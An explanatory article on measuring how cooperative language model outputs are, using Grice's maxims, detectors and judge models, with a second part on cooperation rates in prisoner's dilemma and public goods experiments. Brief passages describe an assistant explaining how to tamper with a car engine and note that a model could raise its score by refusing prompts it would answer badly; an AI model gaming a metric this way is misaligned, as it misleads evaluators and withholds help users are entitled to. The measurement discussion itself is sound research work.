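# Measuring how cooperative language model outputs are, and comparing the rates across models

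## Grice's maxims, detectors and the idea of a cooperative rate

A cooperative rate is the share of a language model's outputs that an evaluator, now usually another program, judges to be cooperative. In most uses, an output counts as cooperative if it breaks none of the maxims of conversation, which are expectations about talk that the philosopher H. P. Grice presented in lectures at Harvard in 1967 and published in 1975. A rate of 90% means that the evaluator found no broken maxim in nine outputs out of ten. "Cooperation rate" also refers to the share of cooperative moves a model makes in a game such as the prisoner's dilemma. This is a different measure, and neither rate can be calculated from the other.

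### The cooperative principle and the four maxims

Grice wanted to explain how people mean more than they say. In his opening example, someone asks how a mutual friend is getting on in his job at a bank, and hears that he likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet". The listener gathers that the friend is the sort of person who might be tempted, though the speaker hasn't said so.

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, explained the gap by an assumption that he thought speakers and hearers share. A conversation normally has a purpose or direction that the participants accept, and each expects the other's contribution to be "such as is required, at the stage at which it occurs", by that purpose. He called this the cooperative principle, and he used the term implicature for the extra meaning that a hearer derives by relying on it. He placed four groups of more specific rules under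 the principle, and work on chatbots usually calls each group a maxim.

| Maxim | What it asks | User's question | Reply that keeps to it | Reply that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | As much information as the exchange needs, and no more | What color is grass? | Green. | I don't know. |
| Quality | Nothing you believe false or lack evidence for | What color is grass? | Grass is green. | Grass is purple. |
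| Relation | Be relevant | When's the next availability? | Thursday at ten. | Please answer yes or no. |
| Manner | Be clear, brief and orderly | What color is grass? | Grass is usually green. | is green grass usually. |

The bad replies about grass come from *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity* (Khayrallah and Sedoc, 2021), and the bad booking reply comes from *How do you Converse with an Analytical Chatbot?* (Setlur and Tory, 2022). A reply can violate the maxim of quantity by saying too little or too much. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (2025) has test items for both. "A dish" says too little when someone is asked what they ate for supper, while "He lives in a house" is a useless addition when someone is asked their neighbour's name and has already given it.

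Grice's list is longer and less tidy than the table. It has two rules under Quantity, two under Quality, one under Relation and four under Manner, and he remarked that Manner might need others. He doubted whether the rule against saying too much belonged under Quantity, because Relation might already cover it. He also thought some rules mattered more than others, since people judge a long-winded speaker less harshly than one who says what he believes to be false. A rate that counts any broken maxim as one failure does not reflect that difference.

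"Cooperative" is a technical term here and is easily misread. Davies (2000), in *Grice's Cooperative Principle*, calls the slide towards the everyday sense "cooperation drift" and uses a real exchange to argue against it. At a department party, someone asks a newly hired poet what sort of poetry he or she writes, and the poet snaps back, "Name me six poets." The reply is rude and unhelpful, but the hearer works out its meaning (you know nothing about poetry, so your question is not worth answering) just as Grice described. Davies also insists that the maxims are principles rather than rules, so a speaker can uphold one more or less well, with a large grey area between clear success and clear failure. Anyone assigning yes-or-no labels therefore has to choose a cutoff within that grey area.

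### Violation and flouting

Grice distinguished four ways of failing to fulfil a maxim. A speaker may violate it quietly, which sometimes misleads the hearer. A speaker may opt out, for instance by saying "my lips are sealed". A speaker may face a clash between two maxims. For example, someone who does not know which town a friend lives in may answer "Somewhere in the South of France", giving less than the questioner needs because they lack evidence for anything more exact. Or a speaker may flout a maxim, breaking it so openly that the hearer looks for a further meaning.

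Grice's best-known example of flouting a maxim is a letter of reference. A teacher writes about a pupil applying for a philosophy job, and says only that the pupil's English is excellent and that he attends tutorials regularly. The teacher must know more than this and know that the reader wants more. He is not refusing to cooperate, since he wrote the letter. The reader concludes that the teacher thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy and does not want to say so in writing.

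A cooperative rate should count an output as a violation only if it breaks a maxim and conveys nothing by doing so. Speakers who flout a maxim break it to convey something, and on Grice's account they still observe the maxim, or at least the cooperative principle, in what they imply. Irony, metaphor, understatement and exaggeration work this way, so a detector that flags every literal breach will count them as failures. *Not What, But How* (2026), which uses a language model to label responses maxim by maxim, acknowledges that the maxims do not directly extend to humour or sarcasm.

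The words alone often do not show whether a speaker has flouted a maxim, violated one or faced a clash between two. The same two sentences about the pupil's English and attendance are a flout if they come from his own tutor, but a violation if the tutor was in a hurry and forgot the rest. If they come from an administrator who has seen only the attendance register and a language test, they are an honest resolution of a clash between Quantity and Quality. This is because a hearer, in Grice's account, works out an implicature from the conventional meaning of the words, the maxims, the context, background knowledge and the assumption that both parties have access to all of these. A detector that receives one output, perhaps with the turn before it, has the words but little of the context.

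Chatbots show the same problem more plainly. A chatbot that replies "I don't know" breaks the maxim of Quantity if it could have given a better answer, but the same reply respects the maxim of Quality if it could not.

Language models also raise the question of intent, since flouting in Grice's sense requires a speaker who means the hearer to notice. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026), a study of models instructing one another in a block-building task, treats it as widely accepted that models have no genuine intent. It therefore uses "flouting" for accidental rule-breaking and for leaving out important information, and keeps "violations" for deliberate breaches. This is close to the reverse of Grice's usage, so anyone comparing figures between papers has to check which convention each one follows. An annotator can avoid the question of intent by asking whether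 a reasonable reader of the exchange would take a further meaning from the output. Answering that still requires the exchange, and sometimes a good deal of knowledge about the people in it.

### The parts of a measurement

The prompt is whatever the model receives, often a question with some earlier conversation. The generator is the language model being studied, and the evaluator labels its outputs. The evaluator may be a group of people, a language model instructed to judge, or a detector, which is a trained classifier or prompted language model that labels each output as breaking a maxim or not. The cooperative rate is the fraction of outputs labeled cooperative.

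In *GriceBench-Detector*, a model published on the sharing site Hugging Face, Pushkar27 gives the example of a user who asks, "What do you think about the latest developments in AI?" and receives the reply "Yes." The detector takes in the question, the reply and a sentence of background evidence as a single text. It computes a score for each of the four maxims, converts the scores to probabilities of violation, and flags every maxim whose probability exceeds 0.5. The code marks the reply as cooperative only if no maxim is flagged. The model's documentation describes a Quantity violation as a reply of fewer than 8 words or more than 38, so "Yes." should be flagged. It would then count toward the total number of outputs but not toward the number of cooperative ones.

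Details like the word limits can make a detector flag good answers. "Green." is a good answer to the question about grass, but a detector that had learned the eight-word minimum exactly would flag it. The calibration setting, by contrast, changes the probabilities but not the labels. Before converting each score to a probability, the code divides it by a fixed number between 0.45 and 0.90. The label depends on whether the probability is above 0.5, which corresponds to a score of zero, and dividing by a positive number can't move a score across zero. Lower calibration values therefore don't change which answers the detector flags, although the documentation describes them as making it more conservative.

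The observed cooperative rate, R, is the share of outputs that a given evaluator labels cooperative. The true rate, C, is the share that are cooperative by a reference standard, normally careful human judgement. The two rates can differ greatly. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026) compares human judgements of whether utterances met Gricean assumptions with the verdicts of an evaluator built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a now old model. People most often marked no assumption as violated, while the model almost always marked the assumptions as violated. This difference came from the evaluators rather than the generated text, but it would have changed the cooperative rate from respectable under the human judgements to close to zero under the model's.

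The two did agree that Manner violations were the most common and that, for most kinds of utterance, Quantity violations came second. Even this ranking may be partly due to the questionnaire, which asked more questions about some maxims and so had more chances to find them violated. It split Manner into four assumptions, Quantity and Quality into two each, and left relevance as one.

### Recall, false flags, precision and F1

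Comparing a detector's labels with the reference standard on the same outputs shows how far the detector can be trusted. In an invented example, careful readers label 100 outputs from one generator and find 20 violations, and a detector then labels the same 100.

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violation | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Cooperative output | 8 | 72 | 80 |
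| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Violation recall, r, is the share of real violations that the detector flags, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. The false-flag rate, f, is the share of cooperative outputs that it wrongly flags, here 8 out of 80, or 10%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 16 out of 24, or about 67%. The true cooperative rate, C, is 80%, but the observed rate, R, is 76%, because the detector wrongly flags eight cooperative outputs and misses only four violations.

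F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The detector's F1 here is about 0.73. Developers often report F1, but it is a poor guide to how a detector will affect the observed rate, because it does not count the 72 outputs that the detector correctly passed. A second detector that caught all 20 violations and wrongly flagged 15 cooperative outputs would also have an F1 of 0.73. But it would pass only 65 outputs, so the same generator's observed rate would be 65% instead of 76%.

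Precision has a different weakness, in that it depends on how common violations are. Suppose the first detector is run on a better generator, with 10 violations in 100 outputs, and r and f stay the same. It now flags 8 violations correctly and 9 cooperative outputs wrongly, so its precision drops from 67% to 47% although the detector hasn't changed. Pushkar27 reports precision of 0.866 and recall of 1.000 for Quality on 1,000 dialogue turns, half of them clean and half with injected violations. That precision would be lower on outputs where Quality violations were rarer, even if r and f stayed the same.

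### How the maxims came to score chatbots

Computational linguists doubted early on that Grice's maxims, which he wrote about people, would transfer to computers. *Rationality, Cooperation and Conversational Implicature* objects that the maxims are not specified sufficiently for computers to use. One way around this is to have people judge the dialogues. Jwalapuram (2017), in *Evaluating Dialogs based on Grice's Maxims*, collected dialogues from popular chatbots and surveyed people, who rated performance on a graded scale for each maxim. The study aimed to see how these judgements correlate and whether they could serve as a metric, since the field had no agreed one.

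A cooperative rate can differ from a satisfaction score without either being wrong. In *Human-AI Interactions Through A Gricean Lens*, Panfili and colleagues (2021) had participants talk to Amazon's voice assistant Alexa and score the exchanges from 1 to 5, while the researchers separately marked where Alexa had broken a maxim. They found violations in both well-rated and badly rated turns.

Khayrallah and Sedoc's diagnostic, Relative Utterance Quantity, needs no human rater but covers only one kind of failure, the tendency of chatbots of the time to answer "I don't know" to almost anything. For each prompt in the training data, it compares the model's length-adjusted scores for "I don't know" and for the reply that actually followed in the data. The result is the percentage of prompts for which the model scores the real reply higher. Using training data neatly addresses the ambiguity of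 "I don't know", since the model should have learned the replies in that data.

On DailyDialog, a collection of about 80,000 turns of practice conversation for learners of English, their baseline model scored the real reply higher for only 28.5% of prompts. Tuning the training settings raised this to 95.3%. Filtering generic replies out of the data, a remedy others had proposed, raised the baseline only to 37.9%. Human ratings of the tuned model improved much less, from 3.5 to 3.8 for coherence and from 2.6 to 2.7 for interestingness on five-point scales. The diagnostic compares a model's scores for given replies, whereas the raters judged the replies it wrote, and Khayrallah and Sedoc point out that other factors also influence such ratings. The diagnostic also requires access to the model's internal scores, and it doesn't label individual outputs.

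*The Gricean Maxims in NLP* (Krause and Vossen, 2024) surveys 78 papers from 1990 onwards. Many of the proposals for evaluating dialogue still relied on human raters applying Grice's categories. Krause and Vossen complain that computational work often reduces the maxims to simplified or binary readings, and that most of it comes from English-speaking or Western settings, although studies of Indonesian, Nigerian and Moroccan conversation suggest that the maxims may need adapting. In one of the newer papers they describe, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could spot broken maxims themselves. Performance varied between models but not significantly between maxims, so the choice of model matters a good deal when a model replaces the human rater.

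## Defining the rate for conversation

Under the usual and simplest definition, an output is cooperative if it breaks no maxim. Some researchers instead label each maxim separately, add new maxims, grade whole conversations on a scale, or look at whether an output helped with a shared task. The choice of definition can affect how even a very short reply is classified. Suppose someone asks a chatbot which bus goes to the airport, and it correctly replies "The 14." The reply meets the simplest definition because it is true, relevant, clear and enough to act on, but it can fail other definitions.

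### Separate maxims, extra maxims and graded scores

*Not What, But How* gives each answer four labels, one per maxim, but no overall label. The study took about 376,000 questions from 57 Reddit forums linked to seven countries and had three fairly small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Ministral 3 14B) answer them all. Llama 3.1 8B then judged all of the roughly 1.1 million answers, with a separate prompt for each maxim.

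The figure for Quality in this study does not measure factual correctness, since the questions were subjective and had no answer key. Under the prompt, the judge marks a violation when an answer contains guesses or facts without explanation. Taken literally, this makes "The 14." a violation, while "The 12, because it's the express service to the terminal" would pass despite being false. The rule may suit subjective questions, such as how to handle in-laws.

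Separate labels preserve differences that a single rate would hide. The study compared the models within 21 groups of questions, covering the three most common topics for each country. Llama did significantly better than Ministral on Quality in 15 groups and significantly worse on Relation in all 21, while Gemma usually did better than both. Whether Llama or Ministral comes second overall depends on how one combines the labels. The Relation finding is uncertain, though, because one of the two people who checked a sample of the labels accepted only 51% of those for Relation.

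Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models in Dialogue*, argue that four maxims are too few for conversations between people and AI systems. They add benevolence, which rules out rude or harmful replies and going along with harmful requests, and transparency, which requires a speaker to be open about the limits of its knowledge, what it can and cannot do, and what it is unwilling to discuss. The reply "The 14." might fail the transparency maxim, since a model working from old training data can't know whether the timetable has changed and arguably should say so.

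Miehling and colleagues break the six maxims down into 13 requirements. Manner, for example, includes using language suited to the recipient's level of understanding. They offer these as dimensions for analysing a conversation, and explicitly do not claim that a good conversation satisfies every one. Counting an output as a failure if it breaks any of the six maxims adds a rule that they did not propose.

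*Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can simulate human meetings and debates realistically. It scores whole conversations from 1 to 10 for collaborativeness, meaning how far the speakers' contributions support shared objectives and help the others reach their goals. A model received 30 turns of a real conversation and wrote the next 30, playing every participant, and another model, o4-mini, scored the result. Over 300 excerpts, the real continuations averaged 5.7. Continuations written by GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4, with an ordinary instruction to sound human, averaged between 8.6 and 9.9.

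Near-perfect scores don't make the models better at conversation, and Kamoi and colleagues treat them as a failure of realism. The scoring guide deducts marks for unwarranted disagreement and for missed chances to build on one another's ideas, and a third of the excerpts came from debates, where speakers are supposed to disagree. Speakers who argue truthfully, relevantly and clearly could follow all four maxims and still score badly on this scale.

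### Contribution to a shared task

VanderHoeven and colleagues tie cooperativeness to what a listener can do with an utterance. In their block-building task, three "directors" each see a different side of a target structure and tell a "builder", who sees only the board, which block to place or remove. Language models play all four roles.

An instruction is fully actionable, in their terms, if it meets two conditions. Let D be the set of facts in the director's private view, W the facts already true of the board that everyone can see, and U the facts that the instruction asserts. The first condition is that every fact in U belongs to D, and at least one does not belong to W. The director must say nothing false and something new. The second condition is that the following ratio equals 1:

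recoverability = size of (U ∩ D) / size of (U ∪ (D \ W))

The numerator counts the true facts that the director states. The denominator counts everything the director states plus the facts that still need stating (D \ W, the facts in D that are not yet true of the board). Suppose a director sees a red block at the bottom, a blue one in the middle and a yellow one on top, and the red block is already in place.

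| Instruction | First condition | Ratio | Main maxim broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue in the middle, yellow on top | Met | 2/2 | None |
| Blue in the middle | Met | 1/2 | Quantity (too little) |
| Red at the bottom | Not met: nothing new | 1/3 | Relation |
| Green in the middle | Not met: false | 0/3 | Quality |
| Blue in the middle, yellow on top, green at the back | Not met: partly false | 2/3 | Quantity (too much) |

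An ambiguous instruction breaks Manner in much the same way as the case in the last row, because U includes the facts from every possible reading, and some of those readings may be wrong.

VanderHoeven and colleagues predict from this that false or irrelevant instructions will lead to failed moves, while instructions that break Quantity or Manner will lead to legal moves that are less often right. These two groups overlap, because an instruction that says too much, in their sense, contains something outside D, so it also fails the first condition and breaks Quality. The formula doesn't penalize padding with true facts that everyone can already see, which they defend by arguing that such facts help to anchor new information. But it gives "Blue in the middle" only a half, although the builder can place just one block per turn and the instruction is a good one. The ratio makes more sense as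 a graded score than as a test that every output must pass.

In the experiments, each turn earned between 0 and 6 points based on what happened on the board: 0 for a failed move, 1 if the builder asked for clarification, 2 for a legal move, and up to 4 more for matching the full design, matching the director's view, leaving no errors on the board, and having utterances that agreed with each other. The experiments also measured how much of the structure was complete after 20 turns.

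When GPT-4.1-mini built alone, with all three views and a list of legal moves that fitted the design, it added 62 percentage points to the structure on average. When copies of the same model had to instruct one another, they added only 10 points, even though every copy could see everything. With private views, they added 5.8 points. Telling the builder to think about what the directors meant raised the gain to 8.7 points, a borderline significant change. The directors used the same model and instructions in both cases, so such a measure describes the whole team as well as the speaker.

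Some broken maxims did more harm than others. Moves failed more often when the builder followed an instruction about a wall that was already finished, which the study counted as breaking Relation. It made almost no difference when one director gave two instructions in a single turn, which the study counted as breaking Manner, although this is a rather mild way of being unclear.

### Recognising a broken maxim

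A model may recognise a broken maxim or work out an implied meaning without following the maxims in its own replies, so scores on tests of understanding do not measure its cooperative rate.

*Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* reports such a test. Each of its 2,250 items has a question and two ready-made answers, one of which breaks a maxim. A model's score is the share of items for which it gives the other answer a higher probability, adjusted for length. OLMo-1B, which was trained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), scored 79%, where guessing would score 50%. This doesn't mean that 79% of OLMo's own answers keep the maxims, since it might write something unlike either option. The paper also reports that most models in Yue and colleagues' study of Chinese dialogues could identify an implied meaning in a multiple-choice test but failed to write a correct interpretation themselves.

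Miehling and colleagues also tested understanding by having three models label 1,000 conversations against 12 of their requirements. They left out honesty as too hard to judge, and labeled 50 of the conversations by hand for comparison. One requirement often affected the models' labels for another. In one conversation, a user asked which wires to cut to "mess with the engine" of a car, and the assistant explained how. Llama 3 70B marked the explanation as off topic because the request might be harmful. The explanation may well have been harmful, but it was on topic. Combining such labels into a rate could count a single fault twice.

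### From labels to a rate

Small failure rates add up quickly under the no-violation rule. If a model follows each of four maxims in 95% of its outputs, and breaks them independently, it follows all four in 81.5% of its outputs (0.95⁴). With six maxims the rate falls to 73.5%, and with 12 requirements to 54%. A model that scores 74% on six maxims may therefore be as reliable on each maxim as one that scores 82% on four.

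Independence is only a convenient assumption. If the same 5% of outputs break every maxim, the rate stays at 95%. If no output breaks more than one maxim, the rate falls to 80% with four maxims and 70% with six. When the labels for each output are available, it is better to count the outputs that break no maxim than to multiply the rates for each maxim.

One alternative is to report the average share of maxims kept, which would be 95% in all of these cases. But an average can hide large differences. Suppose model A breaks all four maxims in 10% of its outputs and none in the rest, while model B breaks exactly one maxim in 40% of its outputs, each maxim equally often. Both keep each maxim in 90% of outputs, so their averages are equal, but their no-violation rates are 90% and 60%. B's users see faulty outputs four times as often, although A's are worse. It's best to publish the rate for each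 maxim alongside the no-violation rate.

Detector errors compound in the same way. If each of four detectors wrongly flags 2% of good outputs, again independently, a model that never breaks a maxim scores 0.98⁴, or 92.2%. If several good models all score around 92% with such detectors, the shortfall may be due more to the detectors than to the models.

Thresholds also affect the rate. Raising a detector's cutoff from a probability of 0.5 to 0.7 can only reduce the number of flags, so the observed rate rises or stays the same for the same outputs. Prompted judges have cutoffs too, though they are easier to overlook. *Not What, But How* describes its labels as binary, but its prompt for Relation offers three ratings: relevant, partly relevant with some off-topic content, and not relevant. If 70 replies in 100 are relevant, 20 partly relevant and 10 not relevant, the rate is 70% or 90%, depending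 on whether partly relevant replies count as cooperative. Quantity also has three ratings, but two of them, too little and too much, are clearly violations.

Calculating a rate of cooperative conversations from 1-to-10 scores requires a cutoff. The guide that Kamoi and colleagues used describes 7 as generally cooperative and 5 to 6 as surface agreement with little real collaboration. A cutoff of 7 would classify a typical human conversation, which scores 5.7, as uncooperative. A score of 5 would be a poor cutoff because the guide's bands overlap, placing it in both "limited awareness of collaboration" and the band above.

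### Refusals, clarifying questions and empty outputs

A refusal gives the user less than they asked for, so a detector that checks only Grice's four maxims may flag it under Quantity, though Grice distinguished opting out from quietly violating a maxim. Adding benevolence to the maxims makes it right to refuse a harmful request, and transparency requires the model to be open about its unwillingness. But under the no-violation rule, a model could fail whether it complies or refuses, because complying breaks benevolence and refusing may break Quantity. The standard has to state which maxim takes priority, or define "enough information" so that it excludes harmful details.

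Researchers have been just as inconsistent about clarifying questions. Miehling and colleagues hold that Relation implicitly requires a speaker to ask when the other person's meaning is unclear. VanderHoeven and colleagues give a request for clarification one point out of six, and count it as a failed move when they calculate failure rates. Kamoi and colleagues include needless repetition in their list of ten kinds of inconsistent or uncollaborative behaviour. Their example is a participant who hears "I will bring the documents" and asks, "So you will bring the documents, right?" although that could be a sensible check in a noisy meeting.

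A transcript of people doing the block-building task shows why penalizing every clarifying question is a mistake. The builder uses a turn to ask whether a block is green, a director confirms that the bottom one is, and that answer lets the builder make the next move. A fairer rule would count a clarifying question as cooperative if the request was ambiguous and the answer would change what the model does next. The rule should still penalize a model for asking about things the user has already explained.

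A blank reply contains nothing false, irrelevant or obscure, so it could pass three of the four maxims. The rate should still count it as a failure, whether the model or the software caused it, because the user got nothing. Replies that stop midway also need care. *Not What, But How* capped every answer at 512 tokens, so some long answers may have been cut off, and a judge could mark those as incomplete or badly organised because of the cap.

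All of these decisions affect the denominator. In a hypothetical test, a model receives 1,000 prompts and answers 880 of them, 792 cooperatively. It refuses 100, half of them for good reason, and returns nothing for the other 20.

| What the rate counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative answers among answers only | 792 / 880 | 90.0% |
| Cooperative answers among all prompts | 792 / 1,000 | 79.2% |
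| Cooperative answers and justified refusals among all prompts | 842 / 1,000 | 84.2% |
| Cooperative answers among prompts without a justified refusal | 792 / 950 | 83.4% |

The first version makes models look best and is the easiest to game, because a model can raise its rate by refusing prompts it would have answered badly. The third is probably the best default for a general assistant, if someone checks which refusals were justified. Whichever version a study reports, it should also give the raw counts of refusals, blanks and outputs without a usable label from the evaluator, so readers can calculate the other versions.

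### Single turns and whole conversations

The share of turns without violations can't be compared directly with the share of conversations without violations, because each turn in a conversation is another chance for a violation. If each turn has a 95% chance of being free of violations, independently of the others, a ten-turn conversation has about a 60% chance of having none, and a 30-turn conversation about 21%.

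For the human conversations in Kamoi and colleagues' study, the judge counted the turns that had each of ten faults, such as evasive answers, interruptions and contradictions. The averages add up to about 5.5 faults per 30 turns, so at least 82% of the turns had none of these faults. The share of whole conversations without any was probably far lower.

An overall score can also miss specific faults. After further training on human conversations, and when writing one turn at a time, GPT-4.1 matched the human collaborativeness score of 5.7. But it produced about 8.6 faults per 30 turns and repeated itself roughly five times as often as the people did. In one of its simulated meetings, the participants do little except agree with one another. Only the fault counts reflected this, though they varied widely between judge models for the same conversations.

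An evaluator scoring each turn separately still needs to see the earlier turns, because repetitions and contradictions can't be spotted without them. When conversations differ in length, the rate also depends on how the scores are combined. If a two-turn conversation is entirely clean and an 18-turn conversation has nine clean turns, then 55% of all turns are clean, the average of the two conversations' own rates is 75%, and half of the conversations are clean throughout. Pooling the turns gives long conversations more weight, which may suit a study of typical replies but not one of typical users.

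### One standard for different purposes

Grice tied cooperation to the accepted purpose of an exchange, which is a reason to object to any fixed standard. A tutor who answers a maths question with "What happens if you factor it?" is deliberately withholding the solution, but a detector trained on ordinary questions and answers may flag the reply for saying too little. A search tool should be brief. A companion app can wander off the subject, and its users may like that. One standard for all three would mostly measure how closely each job resembles answering questions.

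Some evidence supports the objection. Kamoi and colleagues' judge counted 2.56 evasive answers per 30 human turns in one set of government meetings and only 0.04 in another. *Not What, But How* warns that an indirect or elaborate answer may suit a community's norms and still count as a violation, because the maxims reflect Western expectations. It therefore bases its claims about maxims on comparisons between models within one country. A researcher who wants to simulate a real committee also needs a model that sometimes evades questions.

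The usual solution is to include the conversation's purpose in the standard. For a tutor, Quantity could mean giving enough help for the pupil to take the next step, so giving a full solution would violate it. For a search tool, it could mean giving the answer and a source. VanderHoeven and colleagues take this approach furthest, since the target structure in their task determines what is true, new and sufficient. This answers the objection wherever the purpose is clear in advance, and it stays close to Grice's principle.

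When each system is scored against its own purpose, the rates no longer rank the systems. A tutor and a search tool that both score 90% have passed different tests. Whoever writes the purpose also has considerable control over the result. For example, a company that defines the purpose of its companion app as keeping people talking could count padding as cooperation. Fixing the standard before collecting any outputs, and basing it on what the user wants from the exchange, would limit this.

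Cooperation is harder to judge in open-ended chat, because the user doesn't state a purpose and it can change midway. For example, someone who came for a recipe may start talking about the grandmother who used to cook it. Annotators then have to guess what the user wants before they can judge the reply. If they write down their guess first, they can at least separate disagreements about what the user wanted from disagreements about whether the model provided it.

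## Counting cooperative choices in games and advice

In games, researchers don't have to guess what someone wants, because the rules express it in points. Each player picks from a short list of moves, one of which the researcher has marked in advance as cooperative. The cooperation rate is the number of cooperative moves divided by the total number of moves, so researchers can calculate it without judging whether a reply was clear, relevant or sensible.

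### From a reply to a move

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time, without knowing what the other will do.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 points each | Player 0, partner 5 |
| Player defects | Player 5, partner 0 | 1 point each |

Defecting earns more whatever the partner does (5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects). But if both defect, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating. Other payoffs create the same dilemma as long as defecting against a cooperator earns the most, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating with a defector.

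*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, one of which used these payoffs. The prompt gives the rules, lists the earlier rounds and asks for a choice between two options with neutral labels, such as J and F. A program searches the reply for one of the labels. If J is the cooperative option and the reply discusses trust and ends with "Option J", the program records one cooperative move. The study excludes trials where the program finds no label, which were less than 1% of the total.

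Other researchers parse replies differently. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, let a model give a probability for each move, and their software drew the move at random using those probabilities. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, required a single letter, B for blue or Y for yellow, and repeated the prompt until they got one. This keeps every round in the denominator, but readers can't see from the resulting rate how often a model failed to answer.

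Parsing leaves the evaluator almost no discretion, but the labels and their order can still distort the result. In Gao and Raffo's prompt, blue is the cooperative choice and comes first. A model that always picked the first option would score 100%, as Qwen 2.5 7B did. Affonso guarded against this by randomising the letters and the order of the options.

A model can make a cooperative move for reasons unrelated to cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues found cases where GPT-4o worked out that one move was better whatever the others did, but randomised its choice to stay unpredictable. Some of those random choices would have counted as cooperation.

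### Twenty-five models and ten games

The cooperation rates in Affonso's study range from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates pool ten games, although the paper's opening figure labels them as prisoner's dilemma rates. Four of the games are versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In three others, players decide how many of 10 tokens to put into a common fund. The rest involve a shared resource, a restaurant bill split equally, and a bar worth visiting only if fewer than 60% of people go.

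It isn't always obvious what should count as cooperation in these games. Contributions of 0 to 10 tokens need a cutoff or have to be converted to a share, and staying away from a crowded bar may be self-interest. Cooperation is hard to define even in one version of the prisoner's dilemma, where a player gets 7 points for exploiting a cooperator and each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation. Two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 3.5 points a round, more than steady cooperators, but their cooperation rate would be only 50%.

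The models also faced different opponents. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played one another, copies of themselves and a set of fixed strategies, while nine frontier models played only the fixed strategies. One fixed strategy is tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Separating the rounds by the opponent's previous move shows how much the difference in opponents affects cooperation rates.

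| Model | All rounds | After opponent cooperated | After opponent defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Anthropic's frontier models cooperate about 30 percentage points more often than its cheaper Haiku models, which Affonso takes as a sign that the company's training makes more capable models more cooperative. But Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in 72% of the rounds behind the last two columns, and Haiku 4.5's in only 50%. If Haiku had kept its two conditional rates but its opponents had cooperated as often as Opus's, it would have cooperated in about 51% of those rounds instead of 37%, and the gap would have shrunk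 from about 32 points to 17. This correction is rough because some fixed strategies respond to the model's own moves, so a model that cooperates more also gets more cooperation from them.

The mix of opponents can reverse a ranking. Gemini 3 Flash's overall cooperation rate is nearly three times Llama's, but Llama is far more likely to cooperate after a defection. Given their conditional rates, Llama would cooperate more often than Gemini against any opponent that cooperated in fewer than about 24% of rounds.

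Comparisons among the cheaper models are safer because they were all tested under the same experimental design. Cooperation fell across OpenAI's "mini" models, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, but rose across Google's Flash models, from 8.3% to 28.5% and then 56.8%. A company's newer model may therefore behave very differently from the one it replaces. GPT-5 Mini's defection rate was 93.7%, less than double GPT-4o Mini's 49.7%, so Affonso overstates the change when he warns that GPT-5 Mini defects 33 times as often. The paper's headline figure, a 48-fold difference in cooperation, also comes from dividing by a very small number. The same two models' defection rates differ by a factor of about 3.5.

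Small differences between the top scores mean little. The four frontier Claude models scored between 69.0% and 71.5%, but each result comes from fewer than 100 trials, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 63.8% to 79.3%.

An average over ten rounds can also hide a sudden change. The prompt includes the number of rounds, and the opponent can't retaliate after the last one. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1% of ninth rounds and in none of the tenth, while Opus 4.6 went from 55.6% to 56.9%. Gemini 3 Pro's overall rate was 56.2%, but in the final round it was no more cooperative than GPT-5 Nano. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but accepts that they may just not reason backwards from the end of the game.

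### Single games, repetition, reputation and contracts

Tewolde and colleagues kept the games the same and changed the conditions around them. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-30B and two settings of Gemini 3 Flash, and told every model to maximise its own points. They report payoffs instead of cooperation rates, but the rates can be calculated from the payoffs. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 1 point if both defect. Each cooperative move lowers the player's own payoff by 1 point and raises the partner's by 2. The average payoff is therefore 1 plus the cooperation rate, so an average of 1.77 means a rate of 77%. A similar calculation works for their public goods game, in which three players decide whether to contribute to a common fund.

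| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 10% | 3% |
| Repetition with the same partner | 77% | 33% |
| Reputation: new partners, whose past games are visible | 41% | 17% |
| Reputation, with the records of past partners too | 36% | 10% |
| Mediation: players may let a third party choose for them | 83% | 47% |
| Contract: players may agree on payments tied to moves | 84% | 88% |

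GPT-4o, by far the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in the single prisoner's dilemma and accounted for nearly all the cooperation. It averaged 0.72 points, less than the 1 point a player can guarantee by defecting. The newer models almost always defected, as their instructions gave them reason to do.

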